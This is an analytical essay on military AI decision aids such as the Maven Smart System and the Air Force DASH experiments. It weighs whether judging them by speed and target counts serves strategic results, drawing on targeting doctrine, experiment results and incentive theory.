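# AI decision aids judged by speed and volume, and their effect on strategic results

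## What these decision aids do and how they are scored

An AI decision aid is software that gathers data and recommends targets, plans or policies to a person, who then decides. Military writers call it an AI decision-support system, or AI-DSS. Armed forces use them mainly to choose targets, and increasingly for planning and supply. Civil governments use related software to advise officials.

The people who buy and command these systems mostly judge them by speed and throughput, the number of recommendations, decisions or strikes a process produces in a given time. But governments fight wars for political results, and it is an open question whether a faster and more productive aid helps achieve them.

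Military staffs used decision aids long before machine learning. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe older aids as sets of fixed rules. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and the program calculates its range, always giving the same answer for the same inputs. Newer aids extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, a problem shared by the word "aid".

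The literature has no agreed definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offer a practical one. For them an AI-DSS is a system that performs all of six functions:

1. Ingest. The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather, logistics data, even social media posts, and connects them in one constantly updated store.
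2. Generate. From that store it produces information fitted to one person's job. An air defender gets a report of approaching objects and of the units able to intercept them. An officer in charge of artillery gets likely threats in order of priority, with suggestions for who should fire.
3. Enable. Users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
4. Automate. Once a person has approved a strike, the software formats the order and sends it to the right unit.
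5. Share. Other authorized users can draw on the same store, with filters for secrecy.
6. Interface. The software exchanges data directly with older military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

Only the "generate" function produces recommendations. Much of the time saved seems to come from the other functions, which replace a lot of emailing, copying and reconciling spreadsheets.

### The Maven Smart System

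Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are decision aids in this sense, and the best-known American one is the Maven Smart System. Its name comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with machine learning. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds the present system, which merges data and intelligence from many sources for commanders and their staffs.

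The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that controls several divisions, first experimented with Maven in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had nonetheless put Maven at the center of its targeting, and that work is the source of the often-repeated claim that 20 people now do what once took 2,000.

Its use has grown very fast since then. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the top-level headquarters that direct US operations) had licenses. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that the number of people using Maven had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury,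 the US campaign against Iran. The 2025 count of "active users" may not be directly comparable with Mazol's count of people "using Maven", and neither measures how heavily people rely on the software's recommendations.

The Pentagon clearly means to keep Maven. In 2025 it raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a settled place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

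### From objectives to combat assessment

Officers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. At the tactical level, a battery fires on a radar or a pilot bombs a depot. At the operational level, a headquarters runs a campaign, deciding where and in what order to use its forces so that separate fights contribute to a larger result. The strategic level concerns the war's purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* includes in this level both winning a particular conflict and the country's lasting security interests. Maven started with a corps' artillery, close to the tactical level, and has been moving toward the higher levels.

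The end state is the political and military situation that a campaign or policy is meant to bring about. American officers also use a narrower term, the military end state, which *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, defines as the set of conditions that marks the achievement of all military objectives. A force can reach its military end state, for example by destroying every missile site on its target list, while its government still lacks the settlement it went to war for. The manual's first chapter opens by citing the Greek historian Polybius, who held that the object of war was to make an offender mend his ways, not to annihilate him.

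The joint targeting cycle, which has six phases, links the purpose to the strike. *Measuring the Leverage* (Builder, 1993), a RAND study of how to judge the military's part in stopping drug smuggling, uses the example of an enemy who moves supplies and reinforcements over a river with four bridges. Suppose a commander wants to cut them off.

In phase 1 the commander turns guidance from the president and the secretary of defense into objectives, priorities and limits on what the force may attack. One objective might be to leave the enemy army too short of supplies to hold its line. Before any bombing starts, the staff also choose the measures they will use to judge success.

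Phase 2 is target development. Analysts study the whole supply system, not just the bridges, because a target's importance depends mostly on how it relates to other targets. A bridge with a good ford beside it may not be worth a sortie. The analysts check each candidate against the law of war and the rules of engagement, then rank the ones that pass.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out which weapon would bring down a bridge span and how much of it they would need. This is called weaponeering. They also estimate the harm to civilians and are supposed to consider later costs, such as repairing the bridge after the war. In phase 4, planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors. The commander approves, changes or rejects the target list, and orders go out. In phase 5, the units that receive the orders plan the missions in detail and fly them. This phase also includes a check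 on whether the planned targets still serve the objective.

Phase 6 is combat assessment. Analysts estimate the damage, compare the weapons' performance with the forecast and recommend whether to strike again. The first damage report, which essentially covers whether the weapons hit, is due one to two hours after the information arrives. A fuller report on whether the target can still function follows within four to six hours. A daily report covers the larger system, in this case the enemy's supply lines. The results inform the next round of targeting. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

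The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that targeting should serve the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets". The U.S. Air Force likewise says that, without objectives, targeting only matches available weapons to available targets.

### Where software saves time

The US military plans air strikes through a related process, the air tasking cycle, which has a fixed timetable of 72 hours from the arrival of guidance to the start of a day's flying. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. *Beyond Targeting* gives one author's first-hand account of General Tommy Franks's frustration with it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Targets that turn up late can go through a faster track, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

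Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through the cycle and asked where an AI decision aid could shorten it.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What they expect from software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside their study, as mainly strategic planning |
| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | A large speed-up, as with Maven for artillery |
| 3A. Weaponeering | 48 to 18, together with 3B | Quicker gathering of facts; experienced planners still make the choices |
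| 3B. Allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18, together with 3A | Perhaps a few hours, against 12 to 18 now |
| 4. Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Only the time needed for review and approval |
| 5. Execution | From 0, for 24 hours | Outside their study |
| 6. Assessment | During and after | Outside their study; Maven already helps, and language models may speed up damage reports |

By their count, the steps open to acceleration take up 60 of the 72 hours, or nearer 48 on the clock because stages 2 and 3 overlap. These figures are forecasts, since the aid they describe for air tasking does not exist yet. They argue from the Army's experience with Maven and from the scheduling software of delivery companies such as FedEx and Amazon. The delivery analogy seems to fit allocation, which is a problem of getting loads from bases to targets with a limited fleet, but it doesn't help with deciding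 which targets matter.

So the time saved is in the middle of the cycle. People still have to set the objective at the start and find out at the end whether the strikes achieved it. Software can sort damage reports faster, but, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge, analysts often have little evidence for judging whether a target still works. The analysts' estimates also become less reliable the further they move from the direct effect of the bomb. Nor can the attacker's software change how long an enemy takes to repair a bridge or find a way around it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that leaders who have watched some steps shrink to minutes may underestimate the people and time that the judgment calls still need.

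Speed and volume are also different, though people tend to praise them together. A headquarters usually has at least five daily air plans under way at once, with one being flown, another being assessed and the rest being prepared. It can therefore issue a plan with hundreds of targets every day, even if each plan takes three days to make. Shortening the cycle lets a commander react sooner, but more strikes per day also require aircraft and munitions.

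### Measuring the task and measuring the result

Military staffs use two kinds of measures. A measure of performance tracks whether the force did its task. U.S. Air Force examples are 100 combat sorties flown and 98 percent of ordnance delivered. A measure of effectiveness tracks whether the situation has moved toward the objective and the end state, for instance whether an enemy weapons factory has delivered nothing for at least 48 hours.

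In the river example, aircraft have dropped two of the four bridges. The measure of performance is therefore 50 percent, which is a good number for judging the squadron that had the job. The measure of effectiveness is whether supplies still reach the front. Builder asked whether the effort to cut off supplies is also 50 percent successful, and thought that few people would say so. The share of bridges destroyed would come close to measuring that success only if the enemy had been using every bridge to capacity, had no other way across, and needed those supplies to avoid losing. Otherwise the enemy can send more trucks over the two remaining bridges or bring in barges.

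Even stopping an army's supplies may not weaken it, because it may live off the land or not need much. Builder quotes General Jacob Smart on the Korean War, where American aircraft spent a long time attacking supply routes. Smart recalled that it made little or no difference whether the Chinese and North Koreans could fire 50 shells a day or 500, because neither side was moving. The flow of supplies could therefore fall by nine-tenths, which would score very well on a sensible measure, without moving the front. The last link Builder adds, from the success of the supply campaign to the aims of the war, can also fail.

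A measure of a campaign's progress can also influence which targets are attacked. The U.S. Air Force gives an example from the 1991 war against Iraq. Early strikes on key points had the effect planners wanted, cutting off electric power with little destruction of the civilian grid. Aircraft later destroyed many generating plants anyway, partly because measurements showed that Iraq still had plenty of generating capacity. The damage held back civilian recovery after the war. The Air Force says such figures can "take on a life of their own". Calling the destruction of half the enemy's tanks a measure of effectiveness does not make it one unless someone can explain why half matters to the objective.

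Officials praise decision aids mostly for their performance. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, as Harper reported. That figure, roughly 340 targets a day, is a count of tasks done. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has praised AI tools for cutting processes that took hours or days to seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect their proposed aids to reduce errors and staff size and to increase speed and flexibility, all of which are properties of the staff process. Speed appeals partly because of the OODA loop, US Air Force Colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making in conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

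Builder held that the commander who assigns a task should judge what it added to the next larger objective, and that the military's responsibility for such judgments ends where the chain of command passes to civilians. On that view, the office that runs Maven may fairly report targets struck, but the theater commander should judge whether the strikes weakened the enemy in the way intended, and the government that ordered the war should judge whether it achieved what the country wanted.

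## The case that faster decisions win wars

The case for judging decision aids by speed starts with situations in which a correct decision is useless if it comes late. A truck-mounted missile launcher can fire and drive off within minutes, so if an analyst takes an hour to find the firing position, the launcher is gone. Supporters argue that a force that keeps acting second will lose the fights on which a government's political aims depend, so faster decisions help whatever those aims are.

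### Missiles, moving targets and fast opponents

Missile defense is the clearest example. During the Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea, Admiral Brad Cooper said an anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour (Rev transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). Some of these missiles have a range of about 300 miles, and one fired from that distance would arrive in roughly six minutes. The crew needs part of that time to detect the missile and work out where it is going. CBS News reported that destroyer crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

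Defenders may also face thousands of these decisions, too many for any staff to discuss one by one. Cooper (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that US and partner air defenses intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles during the war with Iran. He gave most of the credit to the linking of national air defense systems, so his figures are evidence of how little time defenders have, but not of how much an AI aid helped them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that air defenses could already act at machine speed in the 1980s, when the Patriot and Aegis systems could engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. Missile defense also suits a speed test unusually well, because the task of stopping a missile is almost the same as the desired result, the ship's survival.

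For an attacker, speed matters most against things that move. Croxton reported that, according to Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley, commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. The time saved could easily decide whether an aircraft catches a mobile launcher. It matters much less for a bridge or a factory, and Cooper counted more than 1,450 strikes on Iranian weapons factories alone.

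An opponent can build the same kind of software. In *AGAMOTTO*, a US Army Cyber Institute paper about a planning aid for small units, Corbett (2026) expects AI to drive decisions on both sides and the time for making them to shrink. Junior leaders without such tools would then be at a disadvantage. Chinese researchers already measure their progress by speed. According to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, a system from Xi'an Technological University, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said a team of human planners would need 48 hours for the same job.

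If both sides speed up equally, neither gets ahead. This part of the argument therefore supports keeping up, perhaps very strongly, but doesn't show that a faster aid will win a war. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at the National Defense University, goes further and argues that the side that commits sooner can close off its opponent's options and push the opponent into predictable behavior. On this account, speed changes what the enemy can do, which is much closer to a strategic result than a count of decisions is.

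Supporters also expect software to free people for harder thinking. A planner who no longer copies coordinates between spreadsheets can spend that time considering what the enemy will do next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say commanders could use the saved time to react sooner or to review their plans and explore alternatives.

Whether staffs use the time AI saves to deliberate or to issue more taskings depends on the headquarters. In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, which chained together three AI tools, one to identify what was out there, one to match it with available forces, and one to produce plans. Captain Adam Sochia's team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The team used the saved time for more taskings.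 That may only reflect what the exercise asked for, but it is a reason not to assume that staffs will spend spare hours deliberating.

### What the January 2026 memorandum measures

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this reasoning into policy on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth describes military AI as a race, concludes that "speed wins", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He started seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for decision support from campaign planning to individual strikes.

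Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office to set up several measures:

- Deployment velocity, which presumably means how quickly new software reaches its users.
- Operational cycle time, presumably how quickly those users get through a round of work. Monthly reports to Hegseth's deputy are to focus on this and on deployment velocity.
- System usage.
- "Mission impact". Decisions about which efforts to keep funding will rest mainly on this and on usage.

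Of these measures, only mission impact could count as a measure of effectiveness, and Hegseth does not define it. The office could interpret it as enemy supplies cut off or as targets struck. The other measures are much easier to collect, and all of them can rise while a war goes badly.

Usage is some evidence that a tool is useful if people are free not to use it. But Hegseth weakened that evidence by ordering a budget review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities, which gives commanders a reason to use the software even if it doesn't help much.

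The memorandum is most persuasive about learning. Hegseth wants developers to hear from operators within days and to release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. A force that discovers its mistakes sooner can fix them sooner, so this kind of speed should improve the quality of decisions as well as their number, though how well it works depends on what the feedback is about.

### Twenty people against two thousand

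The best-known evidence for the speed argument comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers and programmers developed the Maven Smart System together. Soldiers practiced finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets.

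*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with people who built and used the system and on a visit to one development exercise. It reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 for the Iraq cell.

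This huge saving in labor is believable. Maven gave the targeting staff direct access to satellite data, highlighted images for analysts and moved each request through the chain of approval. Without it, staff did most of this by hand. But the comparison is loose, because it is between an exercise and a real invasion two decades earlier, and Probasco does not publish the performance figures behind it. Doing the same work with fewer people also does not establish that targeting became a hundred times faster, or that the strikes would have had more effect on the enemy.

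Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is probably enough time to throw out a duplicate, but it is not enough to work out what losing a target would do to the enemy's supply system, unless someone has done that work beforehand.

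General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged the developers by targeting efficiency instead of software milestones. This was a real improvement for a software project because the developers were free to drop ideas that didn't work. They built and tested in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. This is the fast learning that Hegseth wants, and it made the tool better. It worked because soldiers in an exercise soon learn whether they found the right target, but commanders rarely learn as quickly whether hitting a target helped achieve the war's aim.

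### Changing the plan within the 72-hour cycle

The best argument that speed can serve strategy directly may come from air planning. In 2003 General Tommy Franks's priorities changed, and he wanted to hit a couple of dozen targets that his staff already knew about but had not treated as urgent. Under the 72-hour air tasking cycle he had to wait three or four days, while aircraft kept flying against targets that now mattered less. A faster cycle would let aircraft act on a change of strategy sooner.

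The faster track for late targets was too small for Franks's list, and the staff could not simply swap the new targets in. The target list locks 36 hours before flying starts, and each strike on it depends on others. Moving one bomber can mean finding another tanker to refuel it, moving its escort, and reassigning its original target. Those changes lead to others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that, except in the simplest cases, people can't work through all the changes in the time available, and that software could do so and offer the planner a few workable options.

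Faster planning could also be safer. Staffs now keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A shared, constantly updated list would save time and prevent this error.

The same two analysts warn of overtrust in the software and less cross-checking, and they say that acceleration "rarely yields significant operational improvement" unless the military also changes who decides, who checks and who oversees. Much of the necessary data is also out of the software's reach. A program can find two available aircraft and two available pilots for a strike, but if the pilots' qualifications are in a file at their squadron, someone still has to phone and ask whether they may fire the missile.

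Speeding up one step may also move the delay to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect artillery that fires faster with Maven's help to run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up as well, so they also propose an aid for resupply. Stanley drew a similar lesson from the Iran war, that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations using a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks. A commander with a limited supply of missiles needs to know which targets are worth one, and this matters more as strikes get faster.

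### The DASH experiments

The closest thing to a direct comparison between people and software is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Decision advantage is the benefit a force is supposed to get from deciding faster or better than its opponent. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each experiment covers one small part of that process. Software teams get two weeks to build a tool for that part, working with the military crews who would use it.

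After the first DASH, in 2025, the Air Force reported that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. At DASH-2, in Las Vegas in July, six companies and one Air Force team wrote tools for a task called "match effectors", which is choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the developers first watched crews work without software. In the final demonstrations, the organizers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

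The task is harder than it sounds. Captain Steven Mohan, a wargame participant, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a single job may need weapons on two different aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Another participant recalled that handling a tasking took about ten minutes without the AI tools.

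Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, said the tools made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours to read them. The software ranked its solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so nobody had to read them all. But that means the ranking determines much of the choice, and the length of the list hardly matters. A tool that offered only the top three would be nearly as useful to a busy officer, but it would score far worse on volume.

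Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and he said one fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Mohan also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognize a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organize its data better.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three courses of action (worked-out options for carrying out a mission) in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the AI's rate of output was 400 times higher. This seems inconsistent with Ohlund's sixteenfold speed-up in the same experiment, but the two figures are probably based on timing different things.

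Claude added that the ten plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather, and he expected that, for the foreseeable future, people would need to check the plans. The eight seconds do not include that checking. If an officer needed one minute per plan, the ten plans would take about ten minutes. That is still more plans in less time than the human staff managed, but the gain in output per minute falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. A subtle error could easily take longer than a minute to find. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the mistakes and expected later tools to make fewer.

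DASH-3, held that September, did much better on quality. Seven teams again built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. This time the task was to generate whole courses of action. Some problems were routine, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea.

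Henley reports the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators considered 48 percent of these "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (outputs that a language model has made up).

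The gap is large, and some of it reflects how the Air Force set up the test. Ohlund says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that he deliberately put people outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work with classified data on real networks, but here they had unclassified approximations and about 20 pages of new material to read. Under pressure, they forgot or misremembered parts of it.

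The winning tool's developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the software could use. The official account compares the best tool with the general human score and gives no scores for the other tools. Organizers added weather by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed, so the experiment was a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described after DASH-2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

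Some of these caveats don't count against the software. A real war would probably also confront tired, junior people with problems they had not trained for, and a program that can draw on all 20 pages would be valuable to them. The tools may also lead people to consider more options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically chose a particular reconnaissance aircraft when he needed sensors on something, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Considering more options has little to do with speed, and it may be the most promising result in the series.

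Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the DASH-3 outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation for people to build on. That is a more modest claim than 97 percent, and it probably better describes how staffs would use the tools. The 97 percent figure describes the software's suggestions, but the quality of the plan a person adopts after seeing them matters most in practice.

### What "viable and tactically valid" establishes

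The Air Force has not published the exact test it used to judge whether plans were viable and tactically valid. Ohlund said the DASH-3 tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. This suggests that a viable plan is one the available forces could carry out, and a tactically valid plan is a sensible way to do the job. A plan can't contribute to any strategy if the tanker can't reach the bomber. A rise from 48 to 97 percent would mean far fewer plans with flaws like this, at the time when staff are least able to check for them.

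But neither test measured whether destroying the target would weaken the enemy, or whether the enemy would find a way around the loss. In DASH-2 someone had already identified the target, and the software only had to choose how to destroy it. In DASH-3 the organizers supplied the problem and the commander's intent. In the river example from Builder's study, a plan to drop the third bridge could be viable and tactically valid even if the army on the far bank didn't need the supplies. The DASH results are therefore good evidence for one part of the supporters' argument, that software can produce more workable plans in less time, but they don't show whether a war fought with those plans would go better.

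The choice of score matters even more when developers train software to maximize it. Corbett's planning aid for small units learns by trial and error in a simulated village, using published rewards. The software gains 5 points for killing the whole enemy unit and loses 5 if its own squad dies. Each enemy death adds 0.45 points and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. This is a reasonable starting point for a squad ordered to destroy an enemy force. But the rewards don't reflect the purpose of destroying the enemy, so the software can't learn that holding a road without a fight would have served the larger plan better.

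Some supporters of faster decisions also want broader tests. Annett, who expects speed to be decisive, asks the Pentagon to develop measures of decision quality, including whether commanders can control escalation and whether the opponent's behavior changes. Ohlund has also moved in this direction. He described experiments that draw on game theory and give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, 2026). During that round of experiments, vendors and crews still saw live measurements of how well they were executing the process.

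## The case that counting output displaces strategy

Critics of judging decision aids by speed and volume mostly accept that the software is fast. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. The systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

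Feldstein also makes the stronger claim that an excessive focus on the number of targets struck has made a meaningful victory harder to secure. A count that is a poor guide to a war does no damage if nobody acts on it, so the critics have to explain how chasing a high count changes what a force does. They offer several explanations, some of which would apply equally to a slow staff with no software.

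### Effort follows the score

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in banking tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to measures of all kinds, usually taking it to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

As long as officers nominate only targets they think matter, a higher strike count probably means more progress. If their superiors start judging them by the count, officers have a reason to nominate doubtful targets too. The count could then easily keep rising while becoming much weaker evidence of progress.

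Officers can pursue a target count without any AI. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify almost any target as connected to the Serbian government. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the history of targeting, describes the episode, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, who served in that war as a US Navy intelligence officer. The CIA nominated only one target in the war, a procurement office for which its analysts had a street address but no coordinates. They estimated the position from outdated maps, and the bombs hit the Chinese embassy, 440 meters away, killing three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but nobody had updated the military's database. Bad data caused the mistake, and the demand for 2,000 targets probably at most made it easier for a weak nomination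 to get through.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why rewarding the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no reward. One of their examples is that home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and such a bonus would be easy to write.

In their model, the contractor divides attention between what the owner can't measure, such as care over details and helpful advice (t₁), and finishing on time (t₂). An hour spent on either takes the same effort, and the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay. The owner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate *a* for measured timeliness. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the owner, and B(0, t₂) = 0, so a house remodeled with no care is worthless however quickly the work is done.

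If the owner pays any bonus for finishing sooner, an hour spent on speed earns the contractor extra and an hour spent on care does not, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. Then t₁, the time spent on care, is zero, and the job is worth nothing. If the owner pays only the fixed sum, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the owner asks, which produces a job worth having. The owner therefore does better paying the fixed sum alone than adding any bonus, however small.

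For a targeting staff, t₂ would be producing recommendations quickly, and t₁ would be working out whether hitting those targets serves the purpose of the war. The model supports the conclusion that rewarding the number of recommendations can reduce the effort put into t₁, which is what makes the recommendations worth counting. That is a worse problem than the common complaint that a count leaves things out.

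Unlike this contractor, real officers care about winning and about the law, so they won't drop the unmeasured task entirely, and the effect should be weaker than in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when doing one task makes the other easier. This may have been true of targeting when analysts learned how the enemy's supply system worked by compiling target folders by hand, but it is less likely to be true when software compiles them.

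There is some evidence that armies create such rewards. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites a single anonymous source in Israel's targeting division, who told journalists that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. In the United States, Hegseth's January memorandum requires monthly reports on cycle time but doesn't tie promotions to them.

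### When another strike is worth less than it costs

Jack Shanahan, a retired general, oversaw Project Maven in its early years. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, he said that in every American conflict, someone starts asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the prepared list. He asked what hitting a thousand targets a day was supposed to achieve, since ten might be enough if hitting those ten would bring down the regime.

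A sensible staff attacks the most important targets first, so later targets tend to be worth less, but the downsides of striking them don't shrink in the same way. Each strike uses munitions and may kill civilians, turn allies away or give the enemy's population a reason to support its government. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) includes reduced readiness for a different war among the downsides, because the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran and can't replace them quickly.

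Suppose, as an invented example, that striking the nth target brings 10 − 0.02n units of progress toward the end state, so the first strike brings almost 10 units and the 300th brings 4. Each strike also subtracts 4 units for backlash and munitions used. The first n strikes then bring about 10n − 0.01n² units of progress and subtract 4n, for a net result of about 6n − 0.01n².

| Strikes | Progress | Cost | Net result |
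|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 400 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 600 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The best place to stop is 300 strikes, where the gain from one more strike equals the loss it causes. Suppose a staff can manage 200 strikes without software and 600 with a decision aid. A commander who stops at 300 gains 100 units from the aid. A commander whose superiors look only at the count goes on to 600 and ends up 800 units worse off than with 200. Doubling the output to 400 produces the same result as 200.

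The numbers favor the critics because progress falls after the 500th strike, so further strikes do harm even before anyone counts their cost. This happened with Iraq's power plants in 1991. But if the later targets were merely useless, 600 strikes would still leave a net result of 100.

The number of strikes the staff can manage without software matters much more. At 200, it is already close to the best result. If it could manage only 50, its net result would be 275, and an aid would help even a commander who carelessly went on to 500. This may be more realistic for the opening days of a war against a large, well-armed opponent, when there are thousands of important targets and too few people to process them. The critics' argument fits better when a strong force has been bombing a weaker one for weeks.

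Later targets can also matter more than earlier ones. In Builder's example of a river with four bridges, destroying the first three may achieve very little if the fourth can carry all the traffic. Stopping before the fourth would then waste the earlier strikes. Speed helps too, because the enemy may repair the first bridge before the last one falls. So the critics can't assume that a long target list is a bad one. To know whether the next strike is worth making, a staff needs to understand how the targets depend on each other, which a tally of strikes doesn't show.

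### Minutes per recommendation

When a decision aid produces more recommendations, the same people usually have to check them. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, which gives them 4,800 minutes in total. They have 48 minutes for each recommendation if there are 100 a day, and 4.8 minutes if there are 1,000. A reviewer with 48 minutes can look at recent imagery, question where a report came from and call someone who knows the area, but one with less than five minutes can do little more than confirm that the file is complete.

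Feldstein argues that the Pentagon sped up targeting partly by removing steps. Some were a waste of time, such as copying data between spreadsheets, but others, such as requiring a signature before a target moved to the next stage, existed to make someone stop and check. He thinks an officer with about 70 seconds to decide will lean toward approval, even when confidence in the target is low.

The 70-second figure needs care because nobody has published how long reviews took in Iran. It resembles the 72 seconds implied by the Army's goal for a 20-person cell. At the panel, Feldstein derived a similar figure from 1,000 strikes in a day, but that rate is actually one strike every 86 seconds. This is the time available for review only if a single officer handles every strike in turn. Many officers work at once, and staffs may have studied some targets for years before a war. Feldstein's general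 point about approval depends on how much checking took place earlier, not on the exact number of seconds.

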